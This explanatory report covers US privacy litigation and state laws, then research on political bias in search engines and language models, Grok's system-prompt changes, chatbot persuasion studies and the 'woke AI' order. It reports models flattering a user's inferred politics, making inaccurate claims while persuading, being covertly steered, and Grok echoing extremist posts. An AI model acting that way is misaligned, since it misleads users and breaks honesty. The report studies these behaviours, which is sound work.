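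An outside AI supplier is easier to sue. A customer who phoned in a pizza order alleged that her call went through the servers of ConverseNow, which supplies restaurants with an AI voice assistant, and that the company recorded her name, address and card details. A court let her claims go ahead, according to Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*. In autumn 2026, California's governor signed SB 690, which stops private suits under one provision of the state's wiretap law, and urged legislators to extend the ban to more claims about website tracking, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*.

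### The suit over Gemini

The lawsuit that Market Realist cited in support of Vance's worry relied partly on California's wiretap law. Two Google users filed it as a proposed class action in November 2025. Their complaint, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported it, alleged that users could previously choose whether to turn on Gemini in Gmail, Google Chat and Google Meet, and that Google "secretly" turned it on for everyone in October 2025. Users allegedly had to dig through their settings to turn it off. Google denied wrongdoing. California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool* quotes an earlier company statement that Google doesn't use data from Workspace, which includes Gmail, to train its wider AI models without permission. That statement doesn't rule out Gemini processing messages without training on them.

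On July 7, 2026, Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm, a requirement called standing. The users had described data Gemini could have read, such as medical and financial details, but had not identified any that it did read. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), the judge wrote that they had not noticed their data turning up in targeted ads or personalized suggestions. She also refused to consider an order against future tracking because the users could switch the feature off.

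The judge gave the users 21 days to file an amended complaint. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on August 18 that they had done so, which is the latest known step in the case. So no court has decided whether Gemini read anyone's messages unlawfully.

Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends technology companies in privacy suits, says the reasoning could apply broadly, requiring plaintiffs to plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. This requirement sensibly filters out speculative suits, but it is hard on people who suspect covert monitoring, because they can't inspect Google's servers and usually can't obtain a company's internal records until their suit has survived dismissal. State courts are not bound by the federal rule on standing, so some plaintiffs may do better there.

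### A larger case against Google

Another suit against Google reached a jury. The plaintiffs had turned off a setting that was supposed to stop Google from saving their activity, and they alleged that Google kept collecting data about them from other companies' apps. A judge dismissed their wiretap claim early on, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants Dismissal of Wiretapping and Contract Claims* (2022). They went ahead with claims for invasion of privacy, which courts developed long before the internet, and in September 2025 the jury awarded about $425 million. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to overturn the verdict a year later, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026).

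These plaintiffs had two advantages over the Gemini users: evidence that Google had collected data from people in their position, and a setting that appeared to promise it would not.

The award comes to a little over $4 for each of the about 98 million class members. The lawyers asked for $147 million of it, which would leave about $2.80 per person. The judge indicated that they would get somewhat less, according to Law360's *Google Users' Atty Fee To Be In 'Realm' Of $147M, Judge Says*.

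Few people would sue alone for that, so a class action is often the only practical way to bring such a case. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2026), Chrome users allege that Google built "detailed dossiers" on them for targeted advertising. They sued in July 2020, but the court did not certify a class. Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that in June 2026 the judge let most of the disputed claims continue, but only for the individual plaintiffs.

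### Face and voice data in Illinois and Texas

The state privacy law that companies probably fear most is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of face or hand geometry. Before collecting this data, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written release. It can't sell the data. Anyone whose data a company collects unlawfully can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that a plaintiff doesn't need to show any further harm, which removes much of the difficulty that defeated the first Gemini complaint, at least in state court.

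Under these fixed damages, a chain of shops that scanned the faces of 100,000 Illinois customers without a release could owe $100 million for negligence alone. Potential damages were even higher for a time because the court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who clocked in by fingerprint twice a day would have accumulated hundreds of violations a year. Legislators changed the law in 2024 so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method.

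Illinois's biometric privacy law changed how large companies behaved. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over software that suggested names for the faces it recognized in users' photos. People who filed claims received roughly $400 each. Businesses say the law punishes technical errors that hurt nobody, and some of the early suits about employee time clocks fit that description.

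Texas sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the same software under Texas's own biometric law, which requires notice and consent and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. In 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas about $1.375 billion to settle suits over how it tracked users' locations, collected data during private browsing and used face and voice data. Neither company admitted breaking the law.

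The Texas settlements show that public enforcement can cost a company at least as much as private suits, but the money went to the state rather than to the people whose faces and movements were at issue. Texas also had this law for more than a decade before its attorney general sued Meta in 2022, while people in Illinois could sue companies themselves without waiting for the state to act.

### General state privacy laws

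Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, counts 23 states with general consumer privacy laws as of November 2026. Others count 24 because they include Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue (CodaMail, *US State Privacy Laws*, 2026). Jones wrote for a technology trade association that is still asking Congress for a national law.

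Four of the 23 laws have not taken effect, so 19 are in force in December 2026 on the narrower count. Oklahoma's and Louisiana's laws start on January 1, 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). The list crosses party lines and includes Texas, Tennessee and Utah as well as California. Three of the four states that joined in 2026 are reliably Republican.

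State consumer privacy laws have much in common, though people often complain that they are a "patchwork". *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) describes the common model. Companies must tell people what data they collect, but have considerable freedom after that. People can see and delete their data, and in most states they can opt out of its sale, targeted ads and some profiling. Most states also require companies to get consent before handling sensitive data.

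These laws have large gaps. Most exempt small businesses and publicly available data, which may include the forum posts that language models can use to identify people. Most protect people as consumers but not as workers. Fines typically run from $5,000 to $10,000 per violation, but individuals can almost never sue. State attorneys general usually have to bring the case, and many must first give the company 30 to 60 days to fix the problem.

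California's law is broader. It covers employees and job applicants, treats inferences about a person as personal data, and has its own enforcement agency, though individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. Californians can also use a single request to ask all registered data brokers to delete their data. The state strengthened deletion rights again in September 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

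The agency's rules on automated decisions matter most for AI. From January 1, 2027, a business that lets software replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in important decisions about someone must tell them beforehand. It must also explain on request how the software reached its result and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules cover decisions about jobs, pay, loans, housing, education and health care. An employer, for example, could not let a model reject applicants without telling them first. But these duties don't apply if a manager who understands the model's output genuinely reviews it and makes the decision. An early draft also covered profiling people for advertising, but the agency dropped that part after businesses objected.

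Some states restrict the sale of sensitive data more than California does. Maryland bans it, and Delaware passed a law in September 2026 that forbids it unless the sale is "strictly necessary" to provide something the customer asked for, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). California's governor vetoed a similar ban that autumn as "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. In January, Delaware will also start treating inferences that reveal sensitive traits as sensitive data, as *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, another alert from Wiley, explains. This matters a great deal for AI because a company that infers a sensitive fact might otherwise argue that nobody gave it that fact.

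### An example: an illness, a chatbot and an ad

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot that she has just learned she has diabetes. The company that runs the chatbot uses the conversation to show her ads for glucose monitors but doesn't share the conversation with anyone else.

The federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, doesn't forbid this, because it binds only doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, and an ordinary chatbot company is none of these. The Wiretap Act doesn't forbid it either, because she addressed her messages to the company, which makes it a participant. The credit reporting law doesn't apply to an ad for a glucose monitor, though it might apply if the company sold the diagnosis to an insurer deciding whether to cover her. If she were 12 and the company knew it, the company would need a parent's consent.

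That leaves the FTC, whose case would depend on what the company promised. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to personalize ads, but it says it doesn't use those about health. If a company made such a promise and broke it, the FTC would have a strong case for deception. In one similar case, BetterHelp, an online counseling service, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had promised to keep users' health data private and then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. If the chatbot company had clearly disclosed the practice, the FTC would have to prove that it was unfair, and a relevant ad for a glucose monitor is not obviously a "substantial injury".

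State law changes the answer:

| Where she lives | What the company must do before using the chat for ads | Who can enforce the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, which has no general privacy law | Avoid misleading her | The FTC and the state attorney general |
| Virginia, which has a typical privacy law | Get her consent, because a health diagnosis is sensitive data | The state attorney general |
| California | Let her limit the use of her health data, and stop if she asks | The state's privacy agency and attorney general |
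| Washington, which has a health privacy law but no general one | Get her consent | The state attorney general, and she can sue if she suffers a financial loss |

In Ohio, Vance's home state, she could still try to sue for invasion of privacy or breach of contract, but she would probably lose if the company had told her about the ads in its terms. In Virginia the same terms wouldn't be enough, because consent there means a clear and specific act of agreement. If the company didn't get that consent, she couldn't sue under the state's privacy law, but she could complain to the attorney general, who would have to give the company 30 days to fix the violation before suing.

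The right to opt out of targeted ads would help her less than its name suggests because, in Virginia and most similar states, it covers only ads based on what people do on other companies' websites and apps. This company used data from its own chatbot, so she would have to rely on the consent rule for sensitive data. That rule may also fall short. If she mentions only thirst and tiredness and the model infers the disease, the company could argue in some states that it had no diagnosis to protect.

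Other laws would apply if the facts were slightly different. If a pharmacy's website hosted the chatbot and a separate AI company ran it, a Californian might have a wiretap claim like the one against ConverseNow. In Illinois, a user who spoke instead of typing could sue for at least $1,000 if the company made a voiceprint without her written release, though the claim would concern her voice, not her illness.

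The company may not have difficulty getting valid consent. At the June hearing on the SECURE Data Act, Representative Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, said he often scrolls quickly through online policies and clicks "yes" automatically.

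## Is there evidence for the worry about political bias?

Vance's example of political bias was Google's search results in 2020 and 2021. Audits suggest that Google has linked to left-leaning news outlets more often than to right-leaning ones around recent elections, but not that it did so deliberately. Experiments show that heavily slanted search rankings can change how undecided people say they will vote, but nobody has shown that Google's results changed American politics. Evidence of bias in AI models is stronger. Most models lean left by default on most tests, though how far they lean depends heavily on the test.

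### What Google showed and what people opened

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) is the most useful study of the period Vance mentioned. The researchers recruited Americans who agreed to install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. Between April and December 2020, it saved 227,659 pages of results from 459 people. The researchers scored each news site from -1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The New York Times scored -0.26 and Fox News 0.61.

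Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats nearly the same news. The average score of their results differed by only 0.037. The gap grew to 0.096 for the results they opened, and to 0.134 for all the news sites they visited, however they got there. People's own choices therefore separated them more than Google did.

That counts against the theory that Google feeds each side its own news, but Vance's complaint was different. He thought Google gave everyone the same left-wing slant. On that, Robertson and colleagues note that the mainstream national outlets that dominate Google's results tend to score slightly left of zero. They warn against calling this a left-wing bias, because a score of zero means only that equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans shared a site, not that its reporting is neutral. One of the researchers, Ognyanova, said the findings don't let platforms like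 Google "off the hook", according to Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*

In a later audit, *Search engines in polarized media environment*, Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025) looked for a slant more directly. Before the 2024 election, they had software pose as users in several states and search Google and Bing for neutral phrases and candidates' names, including "jd vance". They cleared cookies after each search to limit personalization, and collected 305,901 results. According to a website that rates outlets for bias, roughly half of the news sources leaned left and between 15% and 35% leaned right. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten that appeared most often.

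A conservative who searched for election news that year had good reason to feel outnumbered, but the audit doesn't show why the results leaned left. Search engines favor sites that many other sites link to, and most of the large, widely linked American outlets, such as CNN and The New York Times, count as left-leaning in these ratings. Bing uses a different ranking system and also favored left-leaning sources, which suggests that the supply of news explains more of the pattern than Google's politics do. To show that Google itself added a slant, researchers would have to compare its results with a fair baseline, and people disagree about what that is. It could be the existing mix of news outlets or an even split between left and right.

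Audits of earlier elections reached different conclusions. Makhortykh and colleagues cite one from 2016 that also found more left-leaning sources, and a later one that found mainstream, centrist results regardless of which party's voters supplied the search terms. None of these audits covers 2021.

### From rankings to votes

Robert Epstein, an American psychologist, has done the most to publicize the idea that search results can swing elections. In 2015, he and Ronald Robertson, who later led the browser study, published five experiments in which they asked 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India to research candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw pages favoring one candidate at the top and others saw pages favoring the rival. The slanted rankings shifted preferences by 20% or more in some of the experiments. That percentage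 is relative to a candidate's initial support, not to all voters, so if 50 out of 100 undecided people would have chosen a candidate before searching, a 20% shift means that 60 chose that candidate afterward.

The experiments are good evidence that people trust whatever is at the top of the page, but a poor guide to what happens in a real American election. Most of the American participants judged candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom they knew very little about, and had no other source of information. Every top result in the slanted rankings favored one candidate, which is a far stronger slant than anything the audits found, such as pages of links to CNN and The New York Times.

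Epstein nonetheless told a Senate committee in 2019 that Google had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, an estimate based partly on searches by 95 people. He later estimated that Google had shifted 6 million or more votes to Joe Biden in 2020. Google rejected the 2016 claim.

An invented example shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. If the country has 8 million undecided voters and half would have chosen the Democrat anyway, a 20% shift would gain the Democrat 800,000 votes. The gain falls to 20,000 if only a quarter of these voters research the candidates on Google and the effect is a tenth as large because real results are less slanted and voters also watch television and talk to their families.

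Biden's winning margins in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin totaled about 43,000 votes. An extra 800,000 votes spread evenly across the country would have been enough to decide all three states, while 20,000 would have made no difference. The available data aren't enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth, though the smaller one fits what researchers know about the results people saw.

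Vance went further and claimed that Google's bias changed the country's political system. Testing this would require comparing how similar voters voted after seeing different results, and none of the audits did this. Republicans also gained seats in the House in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a very large effect. The claim may be true in the weak sense that even a small influence can tip a close election, but Vance offered no evidence for a stronger version.

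### Measuring bias in a language model

Vance's real concern was that AI would repeat what he thought Google had done. *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he returned to the subject in a December 2026 speech. More research supports him on this point, but researchers measure political bias in several ways, and their results can differ a great deal.

The oldest way to test a model for political bias is to give it a political questionnaire written for people. The results have usually been left of center. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) repeated this test with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that all six leaned left on each of three questionnaires. The models' answers were also closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of 500 survey questions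 that divide Americans by party.

The researchers then repeated the questions, beginning with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%. When they posed as a progressive Democrat instead, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. Models tend to give the answers people seem to want, which researchers call sycophancy. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Many also guessed that the questioner was an academic or a pollster.

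So part of the measured lean may be the chatbot flattering a user it assumes is a professor. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real for users who don't identify themselves, which describes a lot of ordinary use. But a chatbot that remembers a user's past conversations may well have inferred the user's politics, and could then flatter a conservative just as readily, which is a different kind of bias and arguably no better.

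Questionnaires also reduce politics to one or two scales. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. They argue that a single left-right score hides such differences.

A second approach is to have ordinary people judge the models' answers. Researchers at Stanford University and Dartmouth College put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant, but a milder one. Raters saw Google's models as the least slanted, and could not reliably distinguish them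 or those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from neutral.

The agreement between the parties makes this study hard to dismiss as conservative grievance. Its weakness is that it measures how answers look to people, and a true statement can look slanted to someone who believes the opposite. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, accepts this, but most of the study's questions were about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and had no single factual answer.

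In June 2026 The Washington Post put questions from the same study to newer models. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Google's Gemini gave both more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave both in 57% of cases and only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%, according to The Decoder. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

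Anthropic objected that its models usually have more room to add context, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the results. The word limit surely caused some one-sided answers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini fit two sides into 30 words.

### The companies' own tests

Developers prefer tests that compare how a model treats requests from the two sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes giving six models 1,350 pairs of requests. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model scores well if it helps equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

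Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers, including its own. Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, more often than human graders agreed with each other. More seriously, Anthropic tested its own models with the standing instructions it gives Claude, which ask for balance on political topics, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may affect the results. Its comparison between companies is therefore weaker than its finding that Claude treats the two sides alike.

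For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as stating a political opinion as its own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models and stayed close to objective on calmly worded questions. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

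OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This is only partly reassuring, because the figure includes responses about things like recipes and spreadsheets, which are what most people ask about. At a billion responses a day, 0.01% would be 100,000.

The newest test is from October 2026, when Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 midterm races. Grok is made by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI. Convovo asked about each race three times and told the models to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate, and that Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038. GPT refused to answer 313 times and Grok 375 times.

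Results for OpenAI and xAI show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | What it measured | OpenAI's models | xAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Dartmouth, 2025 | Whether readers saw a slant | The strongest left slant, four times Google's | The second-strongest left slant |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Equal help for both sides | 89% | 96% |
| The Washington Post, June 2026 | Arguments in a 30-word answer | 80% left-leaning only | More often left-leaning only than right-leaning only |
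| Convovo, October 2026 | Choice of candidate | 97% Democratic | 92% Republican |

The tests used different versions of the models, so some of the variation reflects real changes. Conflicting results could also both be accurate for a single model, because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still recommend one side when a user asks for its view. Anthropic's test would give that model a perfect score, while Convovo's would make it look like a party activist.

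Vance's worry about slanted answers to ordinary questions is closest to what the Stanford and Washington Post tests measured. Both found that most models lean left. Other researchers caution against treating the lean as uniform. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes IssueBench, a large test that used realistic requests for writing help and found persistent biases that varied by issue.

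### Where a lean comes from

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. If one political view is more common in that collection, or better written, the model will tend to reproduce it. *MillStone* (2025) cites an experiment in which training a model on politically slanted text meaningfully shifted its output. The developer chooses what goes into the collection, but usually not with politics in mind.

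The developer then trains the model further to be a helpful assistant, a step called fine-tuning that often relies on human feedback. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and the training makes similar answers more likely. If the raters or their guidelines consistently prefer the sort of caution about race or gender that is common among educated liberals, the model will learn it even if no one mentions a party. *MillStone* also cites work by Rozado that found little bias in models before fine-tuning and a left lean afterward. That comparison points to fine-tuning as an important cause, though a model that hasn't yet learned to answer questions is hard to test with a questionnaire.

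An operator can also tell a model what to do. Chatbots usually run with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation and the user normally doesn't see. Changing the prompt takes minutes and needs no retraining. Such instructions can also reduce bias. When the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers and trusted them more, according to Harrison.

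In a June 2025 podcast quoted in Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Vance recalled "how woke the Google searches got" when they showed George Washington as a Black man. The images came from Google's Gemini image generator, not its search engine. Google paused the generator's pictures of people in February 2024 and admitted that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense. This is still a fair example of a company's adjustments going wrong, and much better evidence for Vance's worry about AI than anything he said about search results in 2020.

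### Grok

The best-documented case of an operator steering a model's politics involves Grok, which Musk promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and said the company had removed the instruction.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised tighter controls and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

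In July, after Musk complained that Grok relied too much on the mainstream press, xAI told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologized. It blamed a change to other instructions that was in force for about 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

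The changes show how quickly a few sentences can alter what a model tells millions of people. The method is also crude, since xAI presumably wanted a less liberal chatbot, not one that admired Hitler. Brookings, a think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as power shifted in Washington. But the following June, Grok still gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in the Washington Post's test. The Decoder thinks this is probably because Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their output.

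Convovo's test in October suggests another way to influence a model, through the sources it reads. The researchers let both models search the web. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. In a follow-up, the researchers switched off the search and listed the candidates by name and party. Grok then refused all three times to choose a candidate in 441 of the 479 races. Because the researchers changed two things at once, the follow-up doesn't prove that the sources caused the Republican picks, but it makes that more likely. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that some of the requests to Grok carried extra instructions that the researchers couldn't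 see.

Convovo used the version of each model that other companies build into their products. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said this mattered because most people use the app. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh later used simple workarounds to get similar recommendations from the apps.

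The Grok episodes support Vance's general point that whoever runs a model can bias it, but they fit badly with his focus on the left. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, accuses him of overlooking the one developer who "has been caught" doing it. That is too generous to Google, which also adjusted Gemini's pictures deliberately. But no other large American developer is known to have rewritten its chatbot's political instructions as often or as openly as Grok's has.

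### How far a chatbot can move opinion

A chatbot's political bias matters more if it influences users' views. Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, measured how much a chatbot can change people's political opinions when used to persuade them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points further than a control group that had no such conversation. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would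 have shrunk to about 4.

The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models that the researchers told to supply information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. When told to supply information, the best version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. Accuracy probably falls because models run out of good facts when pushed to produce more.

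For the *Nature* study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in real elections. The American experiment involved more than 2,000 people. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Rand told Scientific American that the effects were modest but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. In Canada and Poland, where voters may have had less fixed views of the candidates, opposing voters moved by around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

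Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to be truthful.

Neither study measured the effect of a slant that people don't notice, which is what Vance feared. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and the researchers paid them to keep listening. An ordinary chatbot with a mild political lean isn't campaigning for anyone, so one conversation should persuade people less, though they may talk to it every day.

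University of Washington researchers tested something closer to Vance's scenario. They had about 300 Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from ChatGPT, which in some cases they had secretly instructed to favor liberal or conservative views. Members of both parties moved toward the slant of the chatbot they had used. The study was small and the decisions were hypothetical, such as how to divide a city's budget, but it suggests that a hidden slant can sway people who would reject it if it were obvious.

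Vance's worries about surveillance and bias would reinforce each other if a company could use what it knew about people to persuade them more effectively. So far the evidence for this is weak. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, including age, party and existing views, the persuasive effect grew by only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The models in these studies had only a short profile of each person, so richer data, such as years of someone's messages, might make them more persuasive.

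People also discount a source they distrust. In a newer experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics. Some were told beforehand that it was politically biased, which made it less persuasive to them. Vance's speeches might have the same effect on Republicans, which would protect them from slanted answers but also make them less likely to accept accurate ones.

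Only 8% of Americans told Pew in October 2026 that they used a chatbot for information about the elections, according to Сизов. But nearly half use AI for news at least occasionally, Schaul reports, so AI's influence may come less from advice about candidates than from which facts people hear.

### The order on "woke AI"

The administration had acted on political bias before Vance gave the interview. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and "neutral, nonpartisan", which means not favoring ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order cites a model that changed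 the race of historical figures, a clear reference to Gemini's pictures.

The order works through government contracts and doesn't regulate what companies offer the public. The White House budget office issued instructions to agencies in December 2025 and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts for language models. A company that breaks them and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. Companies show that they comply mainly by handing over documents, such as their usage policies and a description of the model, and by giving users a way to report bad answers. The instructions don't set a test of neutrality or a passing score.

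Companies responded before those instructions came out. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had to adapt to the new rules at a time when accusations of bias had become a business risk. OpenAI and Anthropic published the tests described above within four months of the order, though both had worked on political bias before it.

The order forbids only intentional bias, but most of the lean that researchers have measured seems to come unintentionally from training data and human feedback. The instructions xAI gave Grok are a much clearer case of deliberate steering. Yet in September 2025, two months after the Hitler posts, the government's purchasing agency agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. Advocacy groups had asked the budget office to bar Grok for violating the order. xAI had withdrawn the offending instructions before the deal, so the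 purchasing agency could argue that Grok complied, but the deal gives little reason to think that officials were policing bias on the right as strictly as bias on the left.

Critics object more fundamentally that the order lets the government decide what counts as neutral. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, says the administration has given no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. The order takes sides on some disputed questions by listing unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas that distort AI models, although many social scientists regard both as ordinary subjects of research. A company that wanted to keep its federal contracts might train its model to avoid these topics, and a later Democratic president could use the same power against a different list of ideas. Brookings warned that pressure to please officials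 by making chatbots more conservative would itself destroy trust in the chatbots.

The government can reasonably reply that, as a customer, it may choose what it buys. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public's questions has good reason to want one that doesn't argue for a party. The order also lets a company comply by being open about its instructions to the model, which would help users whatever their politics.

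But the effect will probably reach beyond federal agencies. A company may prefer to adjust the model it sells to everyone, so a federal contract could spread the White House's idea of neutrality to its other customers, much as California's rules can spread beyond California.

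## What would a single set of national AI rules change?

Congress could keep California's rules from spreading by preempting them. Whether people ended up better or worse protected would depend on what Congress wrote instead and whether it set a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor lets states protect people more than federal law does, while a federal ceiling forbids it. Suppose Congress let shops keep customers' face scans for a year, but one state made them delete the scans after 30 days. Shops in that state would still have to meet the 30-day limit if the federal law were a floor, but could keep the scans for the whole year if it were a ceiling.

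The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can set higher ones, and many do. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is close to a pure ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI explains that it stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while the federal government cut back its own rules on them, because Congress expected competition to serve passengers better. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is a ceiling on some subjects and a floor on others.

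The "federal standard" Vance predicted could be either a floor or a ceiling for state rules. The White House has mostly asked for a ceiling, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed one.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium covered laws regulating AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", a term that included software that scores job applicants or sets prices. It could therefore have stopped states from enforcing many of the rules they might use against commercial surveillance.

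The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that this was unusual, since Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts with a substantive federal rule. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress can't forbid states to legislate on a subject unless it also regulates private companies or people in that area.

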